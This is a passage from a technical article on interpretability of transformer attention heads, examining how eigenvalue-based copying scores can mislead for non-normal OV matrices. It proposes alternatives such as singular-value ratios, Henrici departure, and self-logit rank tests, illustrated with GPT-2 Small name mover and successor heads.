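One can also score a head on a subset of tokens, such as names or weekdays, by giving all other tokens a weight of zero. This is useful for heads that do several things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", from later to earlier pieces of long words, and from one line break to the previous one. A single score would mix these behaviours, but one could calculate a separate score for the tokens involved in each. However, a score on a subset leaves out the head's effects on all other tokens. A head could score 1 on names while raising the logits of unrelated words much more than those of names.

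### Features instead of tokens

Tokens are a poor description of what many heads read. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead, which are networks trained to express each vector in the stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. Kamath and colleagues measure how a head connects two features with the number

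v_tᵀ W_OV v_s

where v_s is the feature at the position the head attends to and v_t is the feature at the position where it writes. To get the contribution on a particular text, they multiply this by the strengths of both features and by the head's attention. An entry of M has the same form, with an embedding as v_s and an unembedding as v_t.

To calculate eigenvalues, we also need to know which output feature corresponds to which input feature. This is obvious for tokens, because each has one embedding and one unembedding, but for features it is a matter of interpretation. In an induction head examined by Luger and colleagues, the strongest connection runs from a feature for "the current token is a line break" to a feature for "say a line break". The head is copying, but the two features have different directions, so pairing each feature with itself would miss it. Pairing each input with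 whatever the head promotes most would make almost any head look like a copying head. The pairs therefore have to be chosen independently of what the head promotes, for example by using independent descriptions of the features.

This head would probably do well on a token-based score too. It matches line endings by sound, so after "gleam" it attends to the line break that followed "dream", but it copies that line break literally. A harder case is another head in the same model, which helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. If the correct answer is "(B) 1945", attending to "1945" should promote "B". But the full OV matrix only shows what the head does with the token "1945" itself, and the label reaches that position from elsewhere in the text.

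*Successor Heads* avoids the pairing problem by using features only on the input side. The researchers extracted ten features, one for each possible last digit, multiplied them by W_U W_OV, and checked which number tokens each one promotes. This shows what the head does, but the resulting table has ten columns and many more rows, so it has no eigenvalues.

Scoring smaller pieces of a head doesn't work either. Luger and colleagues note that several methods break attention layers into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction, which splits copying across many pieces. Each piece's score can only be 1, −1 or undefined.

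### Copying into another subspace

Some heads copy information accurately but write it to a subspace that the unembedding doesn't read. The most important examples are previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on to find the right token. A previous-token head has to keep the previous token's identity separate from the current token's, or later layers couldn't tell the two apart.

Kamath and colleagues traced this in a text where "Aunt Sally" appears once and "Aunt" appears again later. At the first "Sally", a small set of heads turns an "Aunt" feature from the preceding position into a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Later heads use this kind of information to find "Sally" when the model reaches the second "Aunt".

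A copying score for such a head can be badly misleading because it ignores scale. Suppose the first dimension of the stream holds the current token and the second holds the previous one, and W_OV has the rows (−0.01, 0) and (1, 0). The head copies the first dimension into the second at full strength and slightly reduces the first. Its eigenvalues are −0.01 and 0, so it scores −1, the same as a head that only suppresses. The score from the full matrix is also −1 if the embedding and unembedding use only the first dimension.

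The first-layer heads in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* are a less extreme case, since they write mostly, but not entirely, outside the space the embedding uses. Setting G to the projection onto that space could test for copying inside it, but wouldn't show whether the rest of the output is a copy in another form.

To detect a copy in another subspace, we need to replace W_U with something that reads that subspace. The matching score that Elhage and colleagues used for induction heads does this. It has the same form as the copying score of the earlier head, with

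G = W_E W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head. In place of logits, the factor W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gives the amount by which each possible current token would attend to what the earlier head wrote.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) applies several tests of this kind to a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. The researchers multiply the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and measure the strength of the product's diagonal. They also compare the subspace the earlier head writes to with the one the later head reads from, using the cosine similarity between their two closest directions. A high similarity shows that the later head can read some of what the earlier one writes, but the earlier head could still have mixed up the tokens. A third test therefore checks whether a token activates the later head's attention most strongly when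 the earlier head has passed on that same token.

All these tests require knowing which later head uses the information. A model with two heads has only one candidate, but in GPT-2 Small a head in the first layer has 132 heads after it, and MLPs can also read its output.

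## How non-normal matrices can mislead the score

The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can reflect only a small part of what the matrix does. A head can therefore copy at full strength into another subspace and still score −1 because of a component a hundred times weaker.

A real square matrix M is normal if M Mᵀ = Mᵀ M. The diagonal entries of M Mᵀ are the squared lengths of M's rows, and those of Mᵀ M are the squared lengths of its columns, so each row of a normal matrix is as long as the column with the same number. In the full OV matrix, the length of column j measures how strongly attending to token j affects all the logits, while the length of row j measures how strongly token j's own logit responds to all the tokens the head might attend to. Predicting text doesn't require these lengths to be equal. For the three-token head that mostly copies the common spelling of a word, the matrix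 has a first row of length √8 and a first column of length √5, so it isn't normal.

Equivalently, a matrix is normal if one can choose its eigenvectors to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) derives this definition from the first. Symmetric matrices, rotations and the weekday shift are all normal.

Attention heads are usually non-normal because they read from one subspace and write to another. If a matrix M is normal, Mx and Mᵀx have the same length for every x, so M and Mᵀ send the same vectors to zero, and M reads from the same subspace it writes to. But W_OV reads from the subspace spanned by the rows of W_V and writes to the subspace spanned by the columns of W_O. W_V and W_O are separate parameters, so the two subspaces can differ. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase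 and Shimodaira, 2026) measures the overlap of two subspaces by the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. In GPT-2 Small, this sum is 64 for identical subspaces and averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, for random ones.

### Eigenvectors that are nearly parallel

Take a head with two tokens and the matrix

```
M = [ -1  -2 ]
    [  3   4 ]
```

Consider the non-normal matrix [[-1, -2], [3, 4]], where columns correspond to attended tokens and rows to output logits. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, the maximum. But attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 3.

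The eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (2, −3), which are only 11° apart. To find out what M does to token 1, we have to write its one-hot vector in terms of them:

(1, 0) = 3·(1, −1) − (2, −3)

The two pieces on the right are much longer than their difference. M leaves the first piece unchanged and doubles the second, so they cancel differently and give (3, −3) − (4, −6) = (−1, 3). With perpendicular eigenvectors, no piece can be longer than the vector, and this cannot happen. Elhage and colleagues had such cases in mind when they warned that matrices with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

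The head does copy in a weaker sense. Moving all its attention from token 2 to token 1 changes the logits by (1, −1), so token 1's logit is higher than if the head had attended to token 2. It is still lower than if the head had attended to neither. Subtracting the average logit change from each column leaves the score at 1, because the eigenvalues become 1 and 0, even though token 1's self-logit becomes −2.

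### Promotion in one direction only

The next matrix doesn't copy even in that weaker sense:

```
M = [ 0.01  10   ]
    [ 0      0.01 ]
```

Attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 10 and token 2's own by 0.01. The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are both 0.01. The score is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if the 10 were a million.

A longer list makes the effect more extreme. Suppose a head adds 0.01 to the logit of the letter it attends to and 10 to the logit of the next letter, and Z has no successor. The head scores 1. If attending to Z also adds 10 to the logit of A, the eigenvalues move to a circle of radius 10 and the score falls to 0.001, although only one of the matrix's 676 entries has changed. Even if that entry were only 10⁻⁹, the eigenvalues would spread over a circle of radius 4.1 and the score would fall to about 0.002. Rounding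 numbers near 10 to single precision can cause errors larger than 10⁻⁹.

Eigenvalues miss the large entry because they describe the effect of applying a matrix many times, while a head applies its OV matrix only once. Applying the two-token matrix twice reduces its largest entry from 10 to 0.2, and further applications shrink it toward zero, as eigenvalues of 0.01 would suggest. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that eigenvalues can mislead even about repeated application when the number of steps is limited. For attention patterns multiplied across a model's layers, estimates based on eigenvalues were off by seven to eleven orders of magnitude in how much of the differences between positions would survive.

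### Heads with a single direction

If a head has only one channel, its matrix is M = u vᵀ, where v is the pattern it reads and u is the pattern it writes. The only nonzero eigenvalue is u · v, which equals |u||v| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the patterns. The score is the sign of cos θ, so it jumps from 1 at 89.9° to −1 at 90.1°.

The head that reads grammatical number from nouns and promotes matching verbs had no score, because its two patterns shared no tokens. Suppose attending to "keys" still adds 1 to "are", but now also adds 0.01 to "keys" and subtracts 0.01 from "key". The head's eigenvalue is then 0.02 and its score is 1. If the two small changes have the opposite signs, the score is −1, even though the head does practically the same thing.

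Trained heads in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b carry information about number through roughly one direction, so the score of such a head could depend on the sign and angle that one small leak happens to have by chance. In a head with many equally strong directions, small leaks tend to have different signs and angles, so they average out.

### What the eigenvalues guarantee

The eigenvalues fix the sum of the self-logits, because the eigenvalues and the self-logits both sum to the trace. They fix almost nothing else about the diagonal, by a theorem that Peter Fillmore published in 1969. Two matrices are similar if one is a change of basis of the other, which gives them the same eigenvalues. By Fillmore's theorem, if a matrix isn't a multiple of the identity, any list of numbers with the same sum as its diagonal is the diagonal of some similar matrix. *On Fillmore's theorem over integrally closed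 domains* (Stasinski, 2025) states the theorem for matrices over any field, so if the original matrix and the chosen diagonal are real, the similar matrix can be real too.

Borobia (2017), in *Fillmore Theorem for integers*, gives a construction that we can follow by hand. Start with a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 and 2, and suppose we want the diagonal −1 and 4. A first change of basis puts a 1 in the top-right corner, and a second moves the diagonal to the chosen values:

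```
[ 1  0 ]       [ 1  1 ]       [ -1  1 ]
[ 0  2 ]  ->   [ 0  2 ]  ->   [ -6  4 ]
```

In the second step, Borobia takes the identity matrix and sets its bottom-left entry to 4 − 2 = 2, the change needed in the second diagonal entry. Borobia then multiplies the matrix from the first step by this new matrix on the left and by its inverse on the right. Using 1003 instead of 4 gives diagonal entries of −1000 and 1003, but the eigenvalues are still 1 and 2.

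Similar matrices also have the same rank, so the theorem applies to matrices as large as those of GPT-2 Small. For example, a matrix of rank 64 whose nonzero eigenvalues are all 1 can have a self-logit of −1 for 50,256 tokens and 50,320 for the remaining token. Its score is 1, even though all tokens but one lower their own logit.

The theorem allows any choice of basis, but a trained model has a fixed embedding and unembedding that all its heads share. So although the theorem proves that eigenvalues cannot rule out such a diagonal, a head in a particular model may not be able to produce one.

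### The symmetric part

A stronger condition does control every self-logit. Let x be a shift in attention, with positive entries for tokens that gain attention and negative entries for those that lose it. The logits change by Mx, and the number xᵀMx is positive if the tokens that gain attention also gain logits on balance. We can require

xᵀ M x ≥ 0 for every x

Choosing the one-hot vector of token j for x gives M_jj ≥ 0, so no token may lower its own logit. The condition depends only on the symmetric part of M, which is S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, because the rest of M contributes zero to xᵀMx. It holds exactly when S has no negative eigenvalues, in which case S is positive semidefinite. (Some authors call M itself positive semidefinite too, while others reserve the term for symmetric matrices, a choice that the reference page *linear algebra* discusses.)

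If S is positive semidefinite, every eigenvalue of M has a nonnegative real part. The reverse also holds for normal matrices, so a normal matrix whose eigenvalues all have nonnegative real parts has no negative self-logits. This isn't true of non-normal matrices in general. The mailing-list post *Positive eigenvalues imply positive definite?* (Gene, 2020) quotes a counterexample from a *Physics Today* book review, the matrix with rows (4, 9) and (1, 4). Its eigenvalues are 7 and 1, and both self-logits are 4. But moving attention from token 2 to token 1 lowers token 1's logit by 5 and token 2's by only 3, so xᵀMx = −5 + 3 = −2. S is therefore not positive semidefinite, even though the eigenvalues and self-logits are all positive.

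The condition is too strict to use as a yes-or-no test for attention heads. A matrix can satisfy it only if it reads from and writes to the same subspace, and O'Desky's argument about symmetric parts implies that half of the nonzero eigenvalues of S are negative for almost any head. Heads differ in how large these negative eigenvalues are. For a head with one channel, the two eigenvalues of S are |u||v|(cos θ + 1)/2 and |u||v|(cos θ − 1)/2. If cos θ is 0.9, they are in the proportion 0.95 to −0.05, and if the patterns are perpendicular, they sum to zero. Applying the copying score formula to S therefore gives cos θ, whereas applying it to M gives only the sign of cos θ.

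*Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (Nemecek, 2023) overlooks the difference between M and S. The paper starts from the observation by Elhage and colleagues that OV matrices often have positive eigenvalues, and concludes that these matrices must be symmetric positive definite. It then uses the symmetry to identify the OV circuit with operations in an algebraic theory of transformers. But positive eigenvalues make a matrix positive definite only if it is already known to be symmetric, and they don't make it symmetric. The matrix with rows (4, 9) and (1, 4), for example, has eigenvalues 1 and 7 but isn't symmetric. The full OV matrix can't be positive definite anyway, because its rank is far below the size of the vocabulary, so most of its eigenvalues are zero. Elhage and colleagues also observed only that many heads have mostly positive eigenvalues, not that all the eigenvalues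 are real and positive.

A similar problem affects Adhikari's account of the additive head. Adhikari infers from the head's four positive eigenvalues that it amplifies tokens without rotating or inverting them. This is true of eigenvectors, but other vectors can turn a long way. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but it turns the one-hot vector of token 1 by 108°. Adhikari also compares the head's output with the directions of the names, and this comparison supports the copying claim without the eigenvalue argument.

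### Measuring non-normality

Linear algebra has several standard measures of how far a matrix is from normal. They are not established copying scores, but they help in judging how much to trust a copying score.

The simplest check for non-normality is to divide the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values by the sum of the singular values. Unlike eigenvalues, singular values don't depend on whether a head writes to the directions it reads. The ratio is at most 1, by an inequality due to Hermann Weyl, and equals 1 exactly when the matrix is normal. For a head with one channel, it is |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the direction the head reads and the direction it writes. A low ratio means that most of what the head writes is not reflected in the eigenvalues. Multiplying the ratio by the copying score gives the trace divided by the sum of the singular values, which is 1 only if the matrix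 is symmetric and positive semidefinite.

Henrici's departure from normality starts from the Schur form, which one obtains by rotating the basis, with complex numbers if necessary, until the matrix is upper triangular. The eigenvalues are then on the diagonal, and the departure is the Frobenius norm of everything above it. As *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* shows, nobody has to compute the Schur form, because the departure is

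ν = √(‖M‖² − Σ_i |λ_i|²)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm. Dividing by ‖M‖ gives a number between 0, for normal matrices, and 1. The undivided number also limits the damage: no self-logit can fall below the smallest real part of any eigenvalue by more than ν/√2.

Both quantities require the singular values of M, and the small matrix BA has different ones. For the three-token head, BA is diagonal and therefore normal, while M is not. A slightly larger matrix works for everything:

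```
# A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E, as for the score
Q = orthonormal_basis(A, B.T)     # n_vocab x 2*d_head
C = (Q.T @ A) @ (B @ Q)           # 2*d_head x 2*d_head
lam = eigenvalues(B @ A)
sig = singular_values(C)

ratio   = sum(abs(lam)) / sum(sig)
gap     = sum(sig**2) - sum(abs(lam)**2)
henrici = sqrt(max(0, gap) / sum(sig**2))

sym       = eigenvalues((C + C.T) / 2)
sym_score = sum(sym) / sum(abs(sym))
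```

The columns of Q span both the patterns the head reads and those it writes, so C describes M completely in at most 128 dimensions for a head of width 64.

| Matrix | Copying score | Eigenvalue-to-singular-value ratio | Henrici departure, divided by norm | Score of symmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Rows (0.01, 10) and (0, 0.01) | 1 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
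| Number head with a 1% leak | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Rows (4, 9) and (1, 4) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Three-token head | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Weekday shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained W_OV in GPT-2 Small | about 0 | 0.19 | 0.98 | about 0 |

These measures can't replace the score, because the weekday shift is a normal matrix and doesn't copy. They show how much of the head the score describes. If the ratio is 0.002, the score describes almost none of the head, even when the score is 1.

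The last row follows from the same approximations as the spread of random scores. The ratio is about (2/3)√(64/768), and the departure is about √(1 − 64/(2·768)). An untrained head is therefore extremely non-normal, and a departure of 0.9 in a trained head would be low for its shape. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, makes the same point about query-key matrices and compares each one with random matrices that have the same singular values but random orientations. In GPT-2 Small, 141 of the 144 heads differed clearly from this baseline in their symmetry or in how complex their eigenvalues were. Those results don't carry over to OV matrices, since none of the query-key measures in Li's table correlated significantly with OV copying.

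The diagnostics have to use the same matrix as the score. A change of basis in the residual stream preserves M and the eigenvalues of W_OV, but it changes the singular values of W_OV unless it is a rotation. Folding in the layer-normalisation gains can change both the eigenvalues and the singular values.

The eigenvalues of non-normal matrices are also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If M is normal, adding a small matrix E to it moves each eigenvalue by at most the largest singular value of E. If M is non-normal, an eigenvalue can move up to 1/|cos φ| times as far, where φ is the angle between its eigenvector and the corresponding eigenvector of Mᵀ. This factor is 5.1 for the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4), and 100 for the leaky number head. In *Departure from Normality and Eigenvalue Perturbation Bounds*, Ipsen (2003) derives bounds on these shifts that can be computed without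 knowing the changed matrix.

In the matrix with the 10 in its corner, replacing the zero with 0.001 moves the eigenvalues from 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.11 and −0.09. The score drops from 1 to 0.1, though the change is only one ten-thousandth of the largest entry. The numerator is the trace, which depends only on the diagonal entries, so it stays at 0.02. The score drops because the denominator, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, grows from 0.02 to 0.2.

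The easiest way to check a head is to recompute its score a few dozen times, adding new random noise to the weights each time. A sensible amount of noise is the rounding error of the model's storage format, which is up to about 0.4% of each weight for the common 16-bit format bfloat16. If the score changes noticeably, it depends on more precision than the stored weights have.

### Copying on average

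Elhage and colleagues knew that the eigenvectors might not be orthogonal but kept the score. Besides the two reasons already given, they argued that a matrix with positive eigenvalues still copies on average.

This holds exactly for the diagonal because the average self-logit has the same sign as the score. But one token can account for the whole average, as in the Fillmore example.

We can also average over random shifts in attention x, drawing an independent standard normal number for each token. The mean of xᵀMx is then tr(M), and its standard deviation is √(‖M‖² + tr(M²)). Suppose a head's 64 nonzero eigenvalues are all 1 and its 64 nonzero singular values are all equal. Its score is then 1, but its diagnostic ratio can be anything from just above 0 to 1. With a ratio of 0.5, more than 99.9% of random shifts favour the tokens that gain attention. With a ratio of 0.1, about 79% do, and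 with 0.01, only 53%, barely better than chance. So copying on average is a strong property when a head is close to normal, but tells us almost nothing when it is far from normal.

The claim that positive eigenvalues are improbable by default is better supported. Untrained heads are extremely non-normal, yet those of width 64 score within a few hundredths of zero, so non-normality alone doesn't produce high scores. A misleading score also requires either a head dominated by very few directions or a set of promotions that all run one way, as when each letter of the alphabet promotes the next but Z doesn't promote A. Checking the singular values detects the first case, and adding noise to the weights detects the second.

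However, a matrix that is improbable under random weights may still be likely after training, because training favours useful functions. Some heads are useful because they move information from one subspace to another or handle an ordered list. These functions could explain a high score even though chance can't, so one still has to inspect the matrix.

### Measurements in trained heads

The best evidence on how non-normal trained OV matrices are comes from Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*. They examined all 15,936 heads of six models with 2.8 billion to 235 billion parameters, looking for heads where applying W_OV twice gives nearly the same matrix as applying it once, up to a factor α:

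W_OV² ≈ α W_OV

If this holds exactly, every eigenvalue satisfies λ² = αλ, so each one is either 0 or α. The score from W_OV alone is then 1 if α is positive and −1 if it is negative. Between 4% and 8% of the heads in each model came close, with a squared cosine of at least 0.9 between the two matrices. When Feng and Li paired each head's W_O with the W_V of another head in the same layer, no pair came this close.

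In the three models with 13 billion parameters or more, α was negative for 69% to 76% of the heads with the most uniform eigenvalues. Most of these heads would therefore score close to −1. They subtract a vector of the kind they read, as a head would if it were deleting information from the residual stream.

Feng and Li also measured how far these heads are from orthogonal projections, which are normal. In seven models, between 37% and 55% of a typical head's squared Frobenius norm lay outside the projection onto the subspace it reads from. If the relation were exact, this share would equal the square of the normalised Henrici departure, so the departure would be between 0.61 and 0.74, and the lower bound on the ratio of eigenvalues to singular values would range from 0.67 to 0.79. These heads are clearly non-normal, but much less so than untrained ones, and their eigenvalues account for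 most of what they do. The criterion didn't guarantee this result, because the relation can also hold when a head's two subspaces are almost perpendicular.

So for the heads with the cleanest spectra, a faint leak does not explain the sign of the score on W_OV. The other 92% to 96% of heads could fall anywhere between these heads and the untrained baseline.

Another experiment shows that the overlap of the two subspaces doesn't determine the eigenvalues. In 7,304 heads from nine models, Feng and Li scrambled which input direction each head maps to which output direction, but kept the singular values, both subspaces and all the angles between them. Scrambling lowered the squared cosine between W_OV² and W_OV in 98.6% of heads, and the median fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. A large overlap makes large eigenvalues possible, but whether a head returns what it reads, reverses it or mixes it up depends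 on how it maps one subspace to the other.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces of different heads in GPT-2 Small. Of the sixteen possible pairings of weight types, the overlap between what an earlier head's W_V reads and what a later head's W_O writes was closest to chance. This makes sense because the later head's output never reaches the earlier head. The result suggests that the overlap between a head's own read and write subspaces isn't merely due to all heads sharing the same few directions.

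Feng and Li also checked their relation on real text. They took the vectors that heads in four models wrote while processing WikiText passages and passed each one through the same head's W_OV again. In the heads with the strongest relation, the direction barely changed, with median squared cosines of 0.84 to 0.89, compared with about 0.01 in other heads from the same layers. These heads therefore write vectors that are close to an eigenvector. But copying also requires the vector a head reads to resemble the one it writes, and a non-normal head can read a vector that points in a very different direction.

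## Checking the score against each token's own logit

The most direct way to check an eigenvalue copying score is to look at the self-logits on the diagonal of M. Elhage and colleagues considered using these to define copying. In their one-layer models, the self-logits were strongly skewed towards positive values, which agreed with the eigenvalues. But they doubted that any single test, including this one, fully captures whether copying is a head's main behaviour.

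### Four measures of self-copying

There are several ways to summarise how tokens affect their own logits:

- The share of positive self-logits is the proportion of tokens that raise their own logit.
- The mean self-logit is the average change over the vocabulary.
- Top-1 recovery is the proportion of tokens that raise their own logit more than any other logit.
- Top-k recovery is the proportion of tokens whose own logit is among the k that rise most.

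To test for suppression instead of copying, one reverses the sign of M first.

The mean self-logit always has the same sign as the eigenvalue score, because both come from the trace. The eigenvalues don't determine the other three measures, which is why they are worth computing separately. The factors A and B are enough for all four:

```
# A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E, as for the score
for each batch J of 1,000 tokens:
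    C = A @ B[:, J]                    # columns J of M
    d = diagonal entries of M in C     # one per token in J
    self[J] = d
    rank[J] = 1 + count(C > d)         # separately for each column

share_positive = mean(self > 0)
mean_self      = mean(self)
top_k          = mean(rank <= k)       # k = 1 for top-1
```

The ranks require every entry of M, about 2.5 billion per head in GPT-2 Small. But a batch of 1,000 columns takes only 200 megabytes in single precision, and only the ranks and self-logits have to stay in memory. The code reads d from C because computing it separately could introduce a rounding difference that makes an entry look larger than itself.

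### The three-token head

The head with the common spelling, the suppressed token and the rare spelling had an eigenvalue score of 0.5. The columns of its matrix are (2, 0, 1), (0, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which give these self-logits and ranks:

| Attended token | Self-logit | Rank of its own logit |
|---|---|---|
| Common spelling | 2 | 1 |
| Suppressed token | −1 | 3 |
| Rare spelling | 1 | 2 |

Two of the three self-logits are positive, and their mean is also 2/3. Top-1 recovery is 1/3 and top-2 recovery is 2/3.

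Top-1 recovery is lower than the share of positive self-logits because the rare spelling raises its own logit by 1 but the common spelling's by 2. Whether this counts as copying depends on whether we care about the token or the word. Top-2 recovery counts it as copying, but with only three tokens, a random ranking would also score 2/3 on average.

The eigenvalue score differs from all of these because it weights effects by their strength. If attending to the suppressed token lowered its logit by 2 instead of 1, the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 and the mean self-logit from 2/3 to 1/3. The share of positive self-logits and both recovery rates would stay the same.

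Subtracting the average logit change from each column changes the self-logits to 1, −2/3 and 0. The positive share falls to 1/3, but the eigenvalue score rises to 1. The ranks don't change, because the subtraction shifts every entry in a column by the same amount.

### What each measure is good for

Changes in scale also affect the measures differently. The table shows which ones can change when we modify a head or its vocabulary.

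| Modification | Eigenvalue score | Share positive | Mean self-logit | Top-k recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every logit | can change | can change | changes | same |
| Double the head's output | same | same | doubles | same |
| Double one token's embedding | can change | same | can change | same |
| Double one token's unembedding | can change | same | can change | can change |

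Top-k recovery is the best measure of whether a head singles out the token it attends to. It ignores shifts that affect all logits equally. A head that promotes the same few tokens whatever it attends to can get a perfect eigenvalue score, but at most k tokens can count as recovered.

The share of positive self-logits is better for measuring how much of the vocabulary a head copies, however weakly. One should centre W_U first, as for the eigenvalue score. The mean self-logit measures how strongly a head copies, and is the only one of these measures that can distinguish a strong head from a weak one with the same pattern. Comparing it across layers requires some care, because layer normalisation rescales each head's input.

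The eigenvalue score is most useful for copying that involves groups of tokens. A head that copies grammatical number from any word to any word promotes thousands of tokens about equally, so its top-5 recovery could be close to zero even though its eigenvalue score is 1.

Chance also affects the measures very differently. If W_O is random and Gaussian, the head writes in a random direction whichever token it attends to, so top-k recovery averages exactly k/n, or about 0.01% for k = 5 in GPT-2 Small.

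The share of positive self-logits averages 50% for a random head, but it can vary much more than one would expect with 50,000 tokens. If W_V and W_O are both random, the self-logits of tokens i and j have the correlation

cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(u_i, u_j)

where e is a token's embedding and u its unembedding. When all the embeddings lean in a common direction, and all the unembeddings do too, many self-logits therefore become positive or negative together. If both cosines were 0.5 for every pair of tokens, the share would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so a random head could easily reach 70%. Centring W_U removes most of this effect, because the unembeddings then no longer share a direction.

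Even perfect top-1 recovery doesn't show that a head copies precisely, because ranks don't measure the margin between logits. A head with only two dimensions could recover all 50,000 tokens if their vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, but each token would raise its neighbours' logits almost exactly as much as its own. Reporting the typical gap between a token's own logit and the highest other logit would reveal this.

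### Name movers in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a top-5 test to check whether certain heads copy names. They were studying how GPT-2 Small predicts the name of the person who receives something. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model should predict "Mary". They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence about other people, and found three heads that strongly favour the right name. They called these name mover heads.

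The copy score is the percentage of samples in which a name is among the five highest logits when a head is simulated as attending only to that name. The simulation multiplies the residual stream at the name's position, taken just after the first MLP, by the head's OV matrix, then applies the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

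The names came from a list of 100. A head that always promotes the same five names would score about 5%, so the name movers' output must depend on the input name. The average head's score is a useful comparison but not a chance level, because the average includes other heads that copy names to some extent.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, pushed the output toward the wrong name. For these heads, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, which amounts to checking whether the attended name's logit is among the five that fall most. The negative name movers scored 98% on this test, compared with 12% for the average head.

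The test differs slightly from reading the diagonal of M because the stream after the first MLP also contains the first attention layer's output, which can include information about other words in the sentence. The test also covers only names, so a score above 95% doesn't measure how a head treats verbs or punctuation.

To test the heads on other tokens, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, they measured how far each head's output pointed towards the unembedding of the token that came next. Most of the name movers wrote towards this token, including backup heads that take over when the main ones are disabled. The negative name movers wrote away from it. These heads evidently copy or suppress more than names. But this test uses the heads' own attention patterns, so a head with a copying OV circuit could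 fail it by attending to the wrong position.

### Suppression across the vocabulary and in real text

One of the two negative name movers is head 7 in layer 10, the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later examined across the whole vocabulary. It suppresses 84.70% of tokens if we count only self-logits among the ten lowest in their column, and 98.86% if we count any in the lowest 5% (about 2,500 for this vocabulary). By chance, the two figures would be about 0.02% and 5%.

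Many function words are exceptions, perhaps partly because their unembeddings are short. A self-logit is the dot product of u_j with the vector the head writes, so a token with a short unembedding tends to have small entries throughout its row of M. This makes its logit less likely to be among the ten that fall most, even if the head writes in exactly the opposite direction to its unembedding.

McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They selected all pairs of positions where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. They then calculated how the information the head moved from that token directly affected the logits. In 78.24% of cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

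That is close to the 84.70% from the weights, even though tokens in real text count according to how often the head attends to them, and the stream at layer 10 contains much besides the token itself. Treating each position as if it held a single token is therefore a good approximation for this head.

The real-text results also depend heavily on k. In 42.00% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. If this figure comes from the same sample as the 78.24%, the attended token was the most suppressed in only about 36% of pairs.

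But in 90% of the cases where another token ranked lowest, that token was closely related to the attended one. It might be the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, a plural, another verb form, or a longer piece of the same word, as with "keley" and "Berkeley". Counting these as matches would raise the 36% to about 74%. Top-1 recovery can therefore greatly understate how consistently a head acts on words, and allowing for related tokens is more informative than increasing k.

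Such tokens tend to have similar vectors, which explains some but not all of the overlap. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token the head suppressed most was 0.520.

### Targets other than the token itself

A rank test also works when the expected output differs from the attended token. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, generalised the copy score by checking whether a chosen target has one of the top five logits. When the target is the next item in a sequence, this is a successor score.

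In GPT-2 Small, head 1 in layer 9 had a successor score of 87.37% for the numerals from 1 to 97, while the average for all heads was 3.29%. When this head attends to "78", the three logits it raises most are those of "79", "80" and "81". But its copy score on the same numerals was 59%. The two scores add up to more than 146%, so both the numeral and its successor must be in the top five for at least 46% of the numerals.

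A head that mainly promotes the next number can therefore have a top-5 copy score of 59%. With k = 1, the copying and succession scores could not add up to more than 100%, and comparing them would show which behaviour dominates. The eigenvalue score alone can't show this, since it is almost 0.8 for an idealised head that promotes a token and its successor equally.

The choice of targets also matters. The same head had a successor score of 90.63% for number words, but given a month, it didn't promote the following month. In 31.25% of the cases tested, it promoted the next ordinal number instead, such as "third" for "February". No other head did this. A researcher who checked months only against other months would have concluded that the head doesn't respond to them.

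When Lan and colleagues also removed the head from the set of components they had identified for continuing lists of months, the gap between the logits of the correct month and the last month in the prompt shrank by 43%. The head therefore matters for this task although it doesn't promote months directly, presumably because later components use what it writes. For most of the sequences they tested, the correct answer appeared only after the MLP in the same layer.

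They found a similar head in Llama-2-7B. Its successor score was only 33.3%, against an average of 0.46%, but removing it reduced performance on numeral sequences by 57%. So a head can be very important even if it scores only moderately on a test of direct effects.

### Do the ranks predict what heads do?

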